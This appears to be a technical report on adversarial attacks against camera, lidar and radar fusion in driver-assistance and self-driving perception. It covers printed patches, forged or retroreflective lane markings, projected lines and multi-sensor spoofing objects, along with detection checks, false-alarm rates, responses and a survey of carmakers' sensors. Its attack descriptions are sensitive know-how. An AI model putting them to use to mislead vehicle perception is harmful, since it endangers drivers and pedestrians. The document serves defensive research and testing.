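To test a printed patch, the researchers photographed three people on a closed road with a phone on a tripod. They replaced the front camera images in 30 recorded frames with these photographs and kept the original lidar data, which contained returns from pedestrians in similar positions. With the printed patch on the ground, the fused network, BEVFusion-PKU, largely stopped recognizing the three people, and its average score for them fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

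### Why a minor contribution can cause a major failure

The camera normally adds little to these object detectors. On nuScenes, BEVFusion-PKU scored 0.649 with lidar alone, 0.227 with cameras alone and 0.679 with both. An engineer might reasonably conclude from these scores that a false camera image could do little harm.

But the camera's average contribution doesn't limit the damage from a deliberate attack. In a fused layer like the one described earlier, changing a camera feature by $\Delta$ changes a fused feature by $w\Delta$ before any further processing, where $w$ is the learned weight. A small weight reduces this change, but an attacker can choose a pattern that makes $\Delta$ unusually large. Ordinary images rarely contain such a pattern, so testing on them reveals little about this vulnerability.

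Cheng and colleagues traced the difference between the detectors mainly to the part of the network that first processes the images. DeepInteraction, UVTR and TransFusion used ResNet, which builds features from small neighborhoods of pixels. Both versions of BEVFusion used a Swin Transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image, so a patch on the road could affect the detection of a pedestrian several meters away.

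As a possible defense, the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet. Its sensitive areas then concentrated more on objects, which supports their explanation. They did not repeat the patch attack on the retrained network, so they did not measure how much protection the change would give.

The same change might do little for lane detection. An object detector that ignores patterns on the road surface may still detect pedestrians well, since the road is only background, but a lane detector needs those patterns to find the lines. A forged marking lies in the area most relevant to the lane detector, as the patch on the back of the vehicle did for the object detectors.

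Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, had already traced failures in a fused detector to its camera features. They computed the shape and coloring of an object that could sit on a vehicle's roof and hide the vehicle from the detector. The simulated object appeared consistently in the camera image and the lidar data, and the same object worked on many vehicles.

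Tu and colleagues optimized the object against one branch of the network at a time, while still showing it to both, to separate the effects of the two sensors. An object designed to mislead the image branch hid vehicles far more often than one designed to mislead the lidar branch, which had little effect. They also found that adding camera images to lidar made the detector more vulnerable.

The roof object could also make the detector report distant objects that did not exist. The network attached camera features to 3D positions, and inexact matches between pixels and laser points could place false features far from their source. This error is closer to a forged lane line than a missed detection is, because the network adds something that isn't there. DV-3DLane also attaches camera features to laser points, so a lane network could make a similar mistake, although nobody appears to have tested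 this.

Tu and colleagues tried to protect the detector by training it on attacked examples and reducing noise in its internal features. This worked well against attacks that hid vehicles but less well against those that created distant false objects, because retraining did not remove the inexact matches. The same defense may therefore also be less effective against false lane lines, although a line on nearby road may be easier to place correctly.

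### Does adding a sensor help or harm?

By contrast, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that fused networks for two-dimensional object detection were usually more accurate than single-sensor ones and resisted attacks on one sensor better. Without special training, early fusion resisted attacks better than late fusion.

This does not necessarily conflict with Tu and colleagues' finding, because whether fusion helps depends on what it is compared with. A fused network can be safer than a camera-only network, as GeMap was, because its lidar still supplies correct data, but less safe than a lidar-only network, because an attacker can target its camera. Most cars with automated lane centering rely on cameras, so the camera-only network is usually the relevant comparison, and fusion does seem to improve on it.

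Wang and colleagues found that training a fused network against attacks on only one sensor often made the network less robust. This is consistent with the mixed results of training map networks with sensors switched off.

### Blurred cameras and false radar points

Camera-radar fusion produced an even more lopsided result. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two networks for detecting objects and three for estimating distances in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. They disturbed the camera images with seven kinds of blur and a simulated distorting lens. In separate tests, they changed the radar's distance measurements, added false points or removed real ones.

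This table compares each network's results with its own performance before the attack. The ranges cover the networks in each group.

| Disturbance | Loss of detection accuracy | Increase in average distance error |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest vertical camera blur | 14–20% | 37–251% |
| Strongest vertical camera blur | 25% | 116–412% |
| 70% of radar points removed | About 3% | 2–4% |
| 200% error in radar distances | 4–8% | 13–21% |

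The 251% increase is for a single network, Cam&mmWave. The strengths of the camera and radar attacks can't be compared directly, because no common scale relates a blurred image to a missing radar point. Still, the network cannot be relying on the radar very much, since losing 70% of the radar points changes detection accuracy by only about 3%.

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that the object detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match those proposals. This filters out false radar points, which is why the radar attacks had so little effect, but it can also filter out correct radar points that contradict a false camera image. Some of the road-edge and traffic methods described earlier have the same weakness.

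The study is weaker evidence about forged markings, because they leave the camera image sharp. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating each sensor's reliability while the car drives, but they did not test this.

### The cost of fooling both sensors

An attacker can also try to give both sensors the same false evidence. The best-known example is a 2021 study by Yulong Cao and colleagues, *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*. According to Guesmi and Shafique, Cao's team designed a 3D-printed object that affected both sensors consistently, so a fused detector missed it from a range of vehicle positions. A car could then drive into an obstacle in plain view of both sensors.

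Cheng and colleagues attacked the camera because a printed patch was cheaper and easier to deploy than the alternatives. They note that fooling both sensors had required industrial-grade 3D printers, and that attacks with false laser pulses had required photodiodes and laser diodes.

Guesmi and Shafique also describe an object designed to fool a camera, a lidar and a radar together. It combined smooth metal to deflect radar signals, a colored patch for the camera and reflective properties to interfere with the lidar. Such objects could hide a vehicle from all three sensors when placed in the right positions. Having three sensors therefore gives little protection if one object can mislead them all.

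A newer attack adds a false object instead of hiding a real one. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted a false image and a matching cluster of laser points into 400 recorded scenes and deceived a fused detector 85.5% of the time. They simulated an infrared projector and a lidar spoofer directly in the sensor data, so the result does not show how easily someone at the roadside could produce the same false evidence.

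An attacker who wants to show both sensors a false pedestrian needs special equipment and careful timing, but retroreflective road tape should be enough to show them a false lane line. A camera-only attack on lanes may even be harder than an attack on both sensors, since it requires a projector or a specially computed pattern.

### What carries over to lane lines

Most of these attacks tried to make a detector miss a real object, whereas a forged marking adds, moves or hides a line. The difference affects how much evidence the lidar provides against the camera. The lidar still receives returns from a pedestrian's body when a patch hides the person from the camera, but if a projector adds a line to bare asphalt, the only contrary evidence is a normal lidar reading of the road.

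If a network can fail to detect a pedestrian despite clear laser returns, it may plausibly also accept a false line despite the missing reflection. But a lane network is trained differently and might give missing reflections more weight. The task should be easier when the real line is still visible to the lidar beside the false one, because the lidar data then shows where the lane is.

Fused lane detection could be easier to fool than these object detectors if lane networks depend more on the camera, as fused MapTR did for lane dividers. But a short forged marking has to outweigh more surrounding evidence than a patch that hides a single vehicle, which could make the attack harder.

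The way false camera features spread through a fused network probably carries over to lane detection, because it doesn't depend on what the network detects. The finding that similar sensors can give very different protection probably carries over too. The success rates and the distances at which the attacks worked do not.

Two broad studies reflect the same gap. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving vehicles. Its classification includes lane misdetection as a goal, but most of the studies attacked one sensor at a time and only a few dealt with fusion. *Unity is Strength?* (2024) is a benchmark that tests whether fusion makes detection more robust. It includes seven fused and five single-sensor networks, five kinds of lidar attack and six kinds of camera attack. All twelve networks detect objects rather than lanes.

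### The missing experiment

A limited search found no published test of a forged road marking against lane detection that combines a camera with lidar or radar. Researchers could run one with existing technology by laying several forged markings on a closed road and driving past them with a camera and a lidar recording together. The set should include matt white tape, retroreflective tape, real road paint, a dirty road patch, a projected line and an opaque cover over a real line.

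The final test, at least, needs real materials. A program can add a fairly convincing false line to a camera image, but it must also calculate the matching lidar intensity, and the lidar studies described earlier measured neither printer ink nor ordinary matt tape. The researchers should repeat the recordings beside fresh, worn and missing lane lines, and on wet roads, where a lidar may fail to detect the real paint.

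They could then run each recording through a camera network, a lidar network and a fused network, all trained on the same roads. A fourth system would compare the lanes detected separately by camera and lidar, without fusing them. Because all four can use the same recordings, differences in weather, speed or the position of the marking would not affect the comparison.

The main result should be how far each forged marking moves the detected lane center, for example at 20 meters ahead, compared with the same stretch of road before the marking was added. This baseline is necessary because errors also occur without an attack, as when 15% of destinations were unreachable with GeMap. The researchers could also count how often the shift exceeds 0.735 meters, which Sato and colleagues calculated is the drift that takes a centered car out of a highway lane.

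Comparing the projected line with the retroreflective tape would show how the fused network uses its lidar. If the network rejects the projected line but accepts the tape, it is probably using the paint's reflection as evidence of a line. If it accepts both equally, it may be using the lidar only to locate a line that the camera has identified.

An easier first step would be to add a false line to existing recordings and gradually raise its lidar intensity from the level of asphalt to that of road paint. The intensity at which the fused network starts to detect the line would show how much lidar evidence detection requires. This works only if the network uses intensity as an input.

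A fair test should also let the attacker compute a new dirty road patch for the fused network, since a patch computed for a camera network might fail there simply because the two networks process images differently. Finally, the researchers should connect each network to a steering controller in a simulator to see whether a mistake in one frame disappears or grows as the car moves.

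## What should the car do when the sources disagree?

When two lane sources disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. To choose between them, the car needs a third source or a recognizable sign of the fault. It also has to act quickly, because a dirty road patch can make it leave its lane in about a second. But it must not overreact to harmless disagreements, which also occur on ordinary roads.

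### Finding the faulty source

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) distinguishes fault detection (establishing that something has failed) from fault identification (establishing what has failed). With only two sources, a car can usually detect a fault but not identify it.

An earlier paper, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, applies a theorem about computers that test one another. To identify up to $t$ faulty units with certainty, a system needs at least

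$$n \ge 2t+1$$

units, and at least $t$ others must test each one. Three sources can therefore identify one faulty source, but identifying two takes five, because faulty sources may agree with each other, as a camera and a lidar might about reflective tape.

A car needs fewer sources if it can recognize a particular failure. Liang, Jiao and colleagues simulated the dirty road patch in *WIP* and found that OpenPilot's confidence in both lane lines dropped before the car reached the patch or began to drift. If the camera's confidence falls just as it starts to disagree with the lidar, the camera is probably at fault. But worn paint can also lower confidence, and a clean strip of white tape might not lower it at all.

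A physically impossible lane line is a clearer sign of an error. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues discuss a Tesla that nearly hit a concrete barrier, presumably because it mistook sunlight on the barrier for a lane line. They built a check that uses lidar to test whether a detected line lies on the ground. On a one-tenth-scale car, the check correctly rejected a lane when the tape for one line was on a raised platform. It would still accept a forged marking on the road. Chow and colleagues point out that lane lines are a social convention, so no simple physical property distinguishes a valid line from a false one.

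Software can also keep a health score for each sensor. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes how a filter can compare each measurement with its own prediction and give less weight to a sensor whose measurements repeatedly fail to match. In its example, rain disturbs the camera but not the radar, so the filter relies more on radar until the rain clears. This method is less suitable for a forged lane marking, because the camera may have a perfect record until the car reaches the marking. If the filter's predictions already follow the false lane, the filter will give less weight to the sensor that still detects the true one.

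Mobileye points out that a majority vote works for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to brake, but not for the shape of a lane. A median can settle a single position, but taking the median at each point along a lane could join pieces of different lanes into a path that matches none of the sources. Mobileye instead uses a primary system to plan a path, a guardian to check whether that path is acceptable, and a fallback system to supply another path if it isn't. A false alarm from the guardian does little harm if the fallback path is good. But if a forged marking misleads both the primary system and the guardian, the car follows the false lane.

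### Ordinary causes of disagreement

The sources can disagree for many benign reasons. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for example, lists heat, which can change a sensor's calibration, and vibration, which can shift sensors relative to each other. Most of the traces in this table are inferred from how the sensors work.

| Cause | Camera | Other sources | Pattern over time |
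|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks with old and new lines | Detects two sets of lines or switches between them | Lidar may detect either set; traffic follows the new lane | Lasts through the work zone |
| Wet road | May detect glare as a line | Lidar loses the paint; radar still detects guardrails | Lasts while the road is wet |
| Worn paint | Loses lines or has low confidence in them | Lidar returns are weak; the road edge stays in place | Comes and goes with the condition of the paint |
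| Calibration drift | Image looks normal | Curbs, vehicles and lane lines are all out of line with the camera image | Continues from road to road |
| Forged marking | Detects a false, moved or missing line | Curbs and vehicles stay aligned; lidar result depends on the material | Starts at one place on the road |

Calibration drift should be the easiest cause of disagreement to recognize because it affects everything in view. Roadworks are the hardest to distinguish from an attack, since the lane really moves at one place while the guardrail may stay where it was. The paths of several other vehicles are probably the best way to distinguish them.

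Worn paint can also cause a check to reject a correct lane. Chow and colleagues checked whether the detected lines were parallel, properly spaced and visible in the camera image. Their check rejected one lane because the right-hand line had faded, and it failed when vehicles waiting at a stoplight hid the lines.

### How rare do false alarms have to be?

LaneGuard compares the detected lane with a public road map, and its results are a benchmark for any cross-check. It had an 89% detection rate on 80 simulated dirty road patch attacks on recorded drives, and a 12% false-alarm rate on frames from 11,558 stretches of ordinary driving. Sato and colleagues chose the alarm threshold using the same 80 attacks, so the detection rate may be somewhat too high.

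LaneGuard raised no false alarms in a trial on a real highway. When the researchers simulated an attack by shifting the detected lane, it missed the shift in four separate frames. But the route was only 2 kilometers long, and driving it at about 120 km/h takes one minute, or 1,200 frames. Even if every frame were an independent test, a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.25% would be consistent with seeing no false alarms.

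Suppose one check in a million meets an attack. At the rates from the recorded drives, a million checks would produce about 0.89 true alarms and 120,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 135,000 would be real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)}$$

where $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $p$ the share of checks that meet an attack. For half the alarms to be real, $f$ would have to be about $0.89\times10^{-6}$, or less than one false alarm per million checks. If one real alarm in ten were enough, the limit would be about eight per million.

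Even this example probably assumes far too many attacks. At LaneGuard's 20 checks a second, a car makes a million checks in 14 hours of driving. If attacks are much rarer than one per million checks, nearly all alarms will be false even with a very good check, so it makes more sense to limit false alarms to a rate that drivers would accept. A limit of one per 100 hours would allow a false alarm in only one of every 7.2 million checks.

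Requiring several alarms in a row seems to solve the problem if errors in successive frames are unrelated. The table gives the chance that every check in one particular run raises an alarm.

| Alarms in a row | Time at 20 checks a second | Ordinary driving | During an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 12% | 89% |
| 3 | 0.15 s | 0.17% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 0.0025% | 56% |
| 7 | 0.35 s | 0.000036% | 44% |

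A longer attack would offer more than one chance to complete such a run. Requiring seven alarms in a row would therefore meet the target of half the alarms being real, but would add a delay of about a third of a second.

In practice, errors persist from frame to frame. Sato and colleagues tested a rule based on the smallest disagreement in a series of frames, which is much the same as requiring every frame to raise an alarm. It reduced false alarms only slightly and missed many more attacks. Averaging the frames didn't help either. In one typical false alarm, satellite positioning placed the car at the wrong point on the map, so a bend appeared about 100 meters too early. An error like that can last for many frames. If each false alarm had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of seven in a row would be about 6.4%, compared with 0.000036% if the errors were independent.

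A second check with different weaknesses would help more. If a comparison with the guardrail raised a false alarm in 1% of checks, for reasons unrelated to the first check's errors, both would raise a false alarm together only 0.12% of the time. But a car that reacted only when both checks raised an alarm would miss any attack that either one failed to detect.

The acceptable rate also depends on how the car responds. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*, letting any one of three sensors trigger braking would triple the chance of unnecessary braking. A car can make a small correction on weaker evidence than it needs for an emergency stop.

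### Responding within a second

The usual figure of 2.5 seconds for a driver's reaction time comes from ordinary driving. Sato and colleagues based it partly on a California handbook that allows 1.75 seconds to recognize a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to act. They expect drivers to take much longer when the car is steering, because drivers come to rely on the system.

A warning alone would therefore usually come too late. If the car needs 0.35 seconds to confirm a conflict, the driver would begin to correct the steering after 2.85 seconds, almost two seconds after a typical dirty road patch has taken the car out of its lane. At 45 mph, the car would have to detect the conflict about 39 meters before the patch took effect. Higher speeds leave less time, as *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* found for false lines made of sunlight.

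Simulations disagree on how well drivers can counter steering attacks. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) reports that a driver with a 2.5-second reaction time prevented none of the hazards, which arose in less than 1.63 seconds. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, found that drivers prevented 77.5% of accidents with a 1-second reaction time and 48.3% with 2.5 seconds. Their simulation altered the car's planned curvature directly instead of showing the camera a patch, and the alteration may have been mild enough to give drivers more time.

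| Response | Effect in the first second | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the driver | None, unless the warning comes well before the marking | Repeated false alarms encourage drivers to ignore it |
| Hold the last trusted path | Stops the car from following the false lane | Errors grow as the car travels |
| Follow traffic | Provides a path if a suitable vehicle is already in view | The vehicle ahead may be leaving the lane or misled too |
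| Slow down | Cuts speed by about 4 m/s (9 mph) at firm braking | Doesn't correct the steering; a following car may be too close |
| Hand over | None | The car may have no reliable steering until the driver reacts |

The most promising immediate response is to keep following the last trusted path. OpenPilot plans about 100 meters ahead and updates the plan 20 times a second, so a plan from just before the conflict is still useful. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that responds when confidence in the camera's lane detection drops. It reuses the most confident output from the past 0.35 seconds, allows for more uncertainty in the lane lines, and brakes. In simulated dirty road patch attacks, the car's largest drift was 0.1 to 0.4 meters, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 meters with the original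 OpenPilot.

The stored outputs alone cannot explain this improvement. In 0.35 seconds, a car at the simulated speed of 20 meters per second travels only 7 meters, while one of the simulated patches was 96 meters long. The store would soon contain only outputs from the patch, so the other changes probably produced much of the benefit. A better design might keep the last path on which both sources agreed and follow it using the car's motion sensors.

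Such a path would not stay accurate for long. At 20 meters per second, a heading error of 1° would move the car 0.70 meters sideways in two seconds, over 40 meters of travel, using nearly all of the 0.735-meter highway margin. If the car also braked at 4 meters per second squared, it would travel 37.5 meters in 2.5 seconds and drift about 0.65 meters. Holding the path while braking could therefore be just enough to keep the car in its lane until an average driver reacted.

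At the first serious disagreement, the car should probably keep following its stored path and warn the driver, then brake harder if the disagreement continues. It should keep steering until the driver takes over. On a steady stretch of road, a false alarm would have little effect at first, because the stored path nearly matches the real lane.

The car cannot rely on automatic emergency braking alone when the sources disagree. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, braking based on an independent sensor prevented 40.8% of the steering accidents without a driver's help. But every scenario included a vehicle ahead that could trigger the brakes, which would not engage on an empty road.

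Chen and colleagues also warn that responses can conflict. When an attack affected both steering and the measured distance to the vehicle ahead, the simulated driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents. Adding automatic braking and a check on unsafe commands lowered this to between 50% and 51.7%. They attribute the drop to automatic braking overriding the driver, but the driver and command check prevented only 38.3% without automatic braking, so the command check may be at least as responsible.

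### Using lane detection to correct a false position

Some driverless cars locate themselves on a detailed map by fusing satellite, lidar and motion-sensor data. False satellite signals can shift the estimated position sideways, and the car then leaves its lane while correcting an error that doesn't exist. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues used camera lane detection to expose the shift. Their system, LD3, calculates the car's distance from the lane center using the map and again using the camera. It keeps a running total of the differences, less an allowance for ordinary error, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Schön and colleagues used a similar running total to detect lane changes.

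LD3 detected all 562 attacks on recorded drives without a false alarm, on average before the car had drifted half a meter. The researchers added the drift to the original lane measurements instead of recording new camera images from a drifting car.

After an alarm, LD3 brakes at 4 meters per second squared to stop the car in its lane. While braking, it combines the two sources but gives less weight to the one that has reported larger offsets from the lane center, since that source is pulling the car aside more strongly. The car crossed a lane line in only four of the 562 cases and always stopped inside its lane. Braking is not enough if the car continues to steer by a false position. When the researchers used maximum braking without reweighting the sources, more than 75% of the attacks in one set of highway recordings still moved the car dangerously far sideways, even though LD3 had detected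 them.

The same comparison could expose a forged marking if the car used its map position to check the camera's lane. The two sources differed by less than 0.6 meters in ordinary driving, so the car could flag much smaller disagreements than LaneGuard's average gap of about 4.5 meters. But this check requires a detailed map and far more accurate positioning than most cars with lane centering have.

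The correction step could also treat the wrong source as unreliable. If a forged lane lies 1 meter to the left, the camera at first places the car 1 meter off center while the map places it in the middle, so LD3's rule would correctly treat the camera as unreliable. Once the car has followed the false lane, the camera places it in the middle and the map places it 1 meter off center, so the rule could treat the map as unreliable instead. Shen and colleagues report that LD3 also stopped safely when an attacker targeted lane detection during the response, but a version for forged markings should still keep evidence from before the conflict began.

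### Using a camera to confirm radar tracks

Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, gave the camera a much simpler task. After a radar on a golf cart detected an object in three consecutive updates, the software checked the matching part of the camera image and confirmed the object if at least 2.5% of the pixels there were edges. The camera did not have to identify the object or search the rest of the image.

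The check confirmed 158 of 159 real obstacles, but also 80 of 158 image areas that contained no obstacle. In the evening, street lighting and reflections created so many edges that only 26.9% of the check's confirmations were correct. The cart braked in all 33 staged emergencies, but also in all three tests where objects stood near its path without blocking it. Raising the threshold to 8% of pixels reduced false confirmations from 80 to 24, but increased missed obstacles from one to 29.

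A lane check could work similarly. The camera would detect a possible line, and the lidar would check that place for the reflection of road paint. This is easier than detecting the whole lane from lidar data. It should reject a line projected onto the road, but it would not reject retroreflective tape and would not always reject matt tape.

Akula and colleagues could err toward confirming too many obstacles because missing one is usually worse than braking unnecessarily. With lanes, both errors can be dangerous, because accepting a false line can steer the car out of its lane and rejecting a real one can leave it with no lane to follow. The lidar should therefore also search beside the proposed line, where it might find the real paint and give the car another lane to follow.

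## Which cars on sale have lane evidence that does not come from a camera?

In late 2026, some Toyota, Kia and Mercedes-Benz cars can steer by the vehicles ahead as well as by lane lines, and at least the Toyotas use radar to help detect those vehicles. GM's Super Cruise also compares the road with a stored map. But none of the nine carmakers discussed below clearly documents using lidar or radar to find the lane lines or the road edge. Toyota and Kia describe the vehicle ahead as a substitute for lines the car can't detect, so the car would not switch to following that vehicle if the camera clearly detected a forged line.

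The nine are Tesla, Honda, Ford, GM, Toyota, Kia, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Rivian. Other cars may differ. The comparison leaves out BMW, Hyundai, Lexus, Subaru, Volkswagen, OpenPilot and the supplier Mobileye. It also leaves out Huawei, XPeng, NIO, Li Auto, BYD and Xiaomi in China, where several makers have sold cars with lidar.

### Fitted sensors and documented uses

A car can carry a sensor that has no part in lane centering. Volvo's electric EX90 and ES90 came with a roof-mounted lidar from the supplier Luminar, but Volvo never delivered the functions meant to use it, according to Electrek's *Volvo drops lidar for good on EX90 and ES90, pays owner compensation*. No driving function used the lidar, though an owner might reasonably have assumed that it was checking the camera.

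Cars on sale also use sensors other than cameras, but to detect obstacles or control following distance. In *NHTSA Preliminary Evaluation 21-020* (2021), Mercedes-Benz answers the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, which was comparing Tesla's driver assistance with that of other makers. The company says its system becomes unavailable if something blocks either the camera or the radar. The system combines cruise control, which needs radar, with steering, which needs clear lane markings and an unobstructed stereo camera, so the radar requirement doesn't show that radar locates the lane. The stereo camera's second view of a flat road offers little check on a forged line.

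Such documents are incomplete evidence. Mercedes-Benz had several passages of its answer redacted, including how strongly the system can steer. Owner's manuals mainly cover when drivers should take over, so a carmaker could compare the lane the camera detects with radar echoes from a guardrail without mentioning it there.

A car's behavior when the lane lines disappear is indirect evidence of whether it has another lane source. If it stops steering, it probably has no other source good enough to steer by. It might still have one good enough for a cross-check, since a rough estimate can expose a large error.

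### Tesla and Honda

The *About Self-Driving* section of Tesla's Model Y manual lists cameras as the sensors for the car's self-driving features. These include Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which attempts to drive whole journeys. An older Tesla page, *Autopilot Features*, says the cameras detect lane markings, road edges and other vehicles. Tesla may therefore use several kinds of lane evidence, but all of it comes from cameras. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, describes Tesla's omission of lidar and radar as intentional.

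Tesla warns drivers about many of the errors that a second source might catch. Its *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* lists conditions in which Autosteer is particularly unlikely to work as intended, such as old markings that are still visible, strong shadows on the lane markings, pavement seams and other high-contrast lines. These can accidentally mislead a camera in the same way as a forged marking. A shadow or a seam should look quite different from fresh paint in lidar data, but Tesla relies on the driver, with hands on the wheel, to notice the mistake.

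Some new Teslas have no lane centering that could be misled. Stumpf (2025) reported in *Tesla's New Cheap Models Drop Autopilot's Lane Centering* that the cheaper versions of the Model 3 and Model Y, released on October 7, 2025, came without Autosteer.

Honda's lane centering also depends on a camera. Honda's *Lane Keeping Assist System (LKAS)* gives an operating range of about 45 to 90 mph and tells drivers to keep stickers away from the camera. Honda's *Traffic Jam Assist* describes a separate function that steers in heavy traffic once it has detected the lane lines. In such traffic, Toyota's system may steer by the vehicles ahead instead, but Honda describes its function as steering by the lines.

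### Ford and GM

Ford's account of its hands-free system, BlueCruise, is the hardest to interpret. Ford's *Designed for Trust* (2026) states that BlueCruise uses radar, cameras and other sensors to read lane markings. Ford also tells drivers that both the camera and the radar need to recognize lane lines for the system to operate.

Ford's wording is weak evidence that BlueCruise has a lane source independent of the camera, because Ford doesn't disclose which sensor does which job. Read literally, the wording would mean that the radar detects painted lines, but Feng's measurements showed that ordinary road markings return too little power for a radar to detect. Ford has probably described the sensors as a group, with the camera finding the lines and the radar finding other vehicles.

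When Ford's BlueCruise loses the lane lines, it displays "RESUME CONTROL" and sounds a warning. Ford says on its customer website that the system won't engage in a lane that is too narrow, too wide or without visible markings, and may disengage if it is already running. These safeguards respond to missing or implausible lines, so a false line that forms a lane of ordinary width would not trigger them.

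When a large truck is in the next lane, BlueCruise also moves the car slightly away from it while keeping the car in its own lane. The system needs a lane estimate to do this, but Ford doesn't describe the truck as evidence of where the lane is.

Super Cruise, GM's hands-free system, uses lidar data, but the lidar is on survey vehicles rather than customers' cars, as GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026) explains. The survey vehicles scan the roads to make a detailed map, which customers' cars download and match against what their own sensors detect. GM's *Autonomous Driving* says that cameras, sensors and "LiDAR map data" identify lane markings, which could give the impression that the cars themselves have lidar.

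GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features* says the windshield camera detects the marked lanes and the long-range radar detects other vehicles. OnStar's *Super Cruise* says the system works only if the cameras can detect lane markings, so the map doesn't replace the cameras.

A forged marking can't change the stored map, but it might make the car misjudge its position on it. If the car lined up the map with the false line, the two would appear to agree. Satellite positioning with real-time corrections, which Super Cruise also uses, should limit this error. GM says the map helps the car interpret the markings it detects. That could serve as a cross-check, but GM doesn't explain in that description what happens when the map and the camera conflict.

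### Why cars steer by the vehicle ahead

Steering by the vehicle ahead solves a practical problem in slow traffic, when that vehicle hides the lines. Suppose it is 1.8 meters wide and 5 meters from the camera, in the middle of a 3.6-meter lane. Its sides are 0.9 meters from the center of the lane, and the lines are 1.8 meters from the center. The camera's line of sight past the side of the vehicle meets the lane line at a distance of

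$$5\times\frac{1.8}{0.9}=10\text{ meters}$$

Tesla and Mercedes-Benz both warn that a vehicle close ahead can block the camera's view. With a gap of 45 meters, the camera could follow the lane lines for up to 90 meters, so this problem largely disappears at normal highway distances.

Toyota's *LTA (Lane Tracing Assist)* describes the version of its lane centering in the Safety Sense 3.0 package. On clearly marked roads, the system uses the front camera and radar to detect the lane lines and surrounding vehicles. Toyota, like Ford, describes these sensors together. When the lines are missing or hard to see, as in a traffic jam, the car can steer by the path of the vehicles ahead and around it.

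An older manual for the Toyota RAV4, in ManualsLib's *LTA (Lane Tracing Assist)*, describes each sensor's role more precisely. The camera detects the lines, while the camera and radar together detect vehicles ahead. That version of the system followed the position of a single vehicle ahead, according to another page of the manual on ManualsLib. The newer version can use several vehicles, which should make it harder for one driver to mislead the car, though Toyota doesn't explain how the car weighs their paths.

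The 2023 Toyota Sienna manual on Manuals.online excludes small vehicles such as motorcycles. This makes sense because a motorcycle can ride well to one side of the lane, so its path is a poor guide to the center.

According to Kia's *Lane Following Assist*, a page from a 2027 manual, the car can steer by both lane lines at up to 120 mph, but by the vehicle ahead only at up to 45 mph. If it loses the lines while steering by them, it steers by the vehicle ahead. Another Kia manual page, *Lane Following Assist (LFA)*, confirms that the function detects lane markings, a vehicle ahead, or both.

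According to its 2021 manual, Mercedes-Benz's steering assistance works at up to 130 mph and uses lane markings and vehicles ahead as references "depending on the speed driven". In some countries, it can also use surrounding traffic at lower speeds. Unlike Toyota and Kia, Mercedes-Benz doesn't limit the use of vehicles ahead to times when the lines are unclear. Its system might therefore combine lane markings and vehicles ahead all the time, or switch between them as the speed changes.

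| System | When it uses other vehicles | Speed limit for doing so | Sensors that detect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota, Safety Sense 3.0 | Lines missing or hard to see | None given | Front camera and radar |
| Toyota RAV4, older manual | Lines missing or hard to see | None given | Front camera and radar |
| Kia, 2027 manual | Lines lost while steering by them | 45 mph | Not disclosed |
| Mercedes-Benz, 2021 manual | Depends on speed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

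The entries describe what the makers tell drivers on the pages cited, and a full technical specification might fill the gaps.

Kia gives no reason for its limit of 45 mph. At that speed, with a 1.5-second gap, the vehicle ahead is about 30 meters away. With the 0.5° sensor error and 0.25 meters of wandering assumed earlier, estimating the lane center from that vehicle's path would give a typical error of 0.36 meters. At 65 mph, the gap would be 44 meters and the error 0.46 meters. That increase is modest, so the limit may have more to do with safety, because at higher speeds the driver has less time to react if the vehicle ahead leaves its lane.

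### What this does against a forged marking

Falling back on other vehicles helps most when an attacker covers or removes the real lines. If a Kia lost the lines at 40 mph, it could follow the vehicle ahead past the covered stretch. At 60 mph it would stop steering, and the green light on the instrument panel would change to blinking white, then gray. An attacker who hid the lines on a fast road could therefore turn off the automatic steering but not control where the car went. The car would drift only as far as its heading and the road's slope took it, but an inattentive driver might not notice in time.

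An added line gives the camera something to detect, so neither Toyota's nor Kia's condition for using other vehicles applies. The same is true of a dirty road patch, unless it lowers the camera's confidence so far that the car treats the lines as lost. In that case, switching to other vehicles might happen to protect the car. Liang, Jiao and colleagues found such a drop in OpenPilot's confidence, but it is uncertain whether Toyota's or Kia's software would respond in the same way.

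Toyota's system already detects both lane lines and the paths of other vehicles, so it could provide more protection without new hardware by comparing the two while the lines are clear. The car would have to keep the paths separate from the camera's lane estimate and tolerate ordinary lane changes. Toyota doesn't say whether its software makes this comparison.

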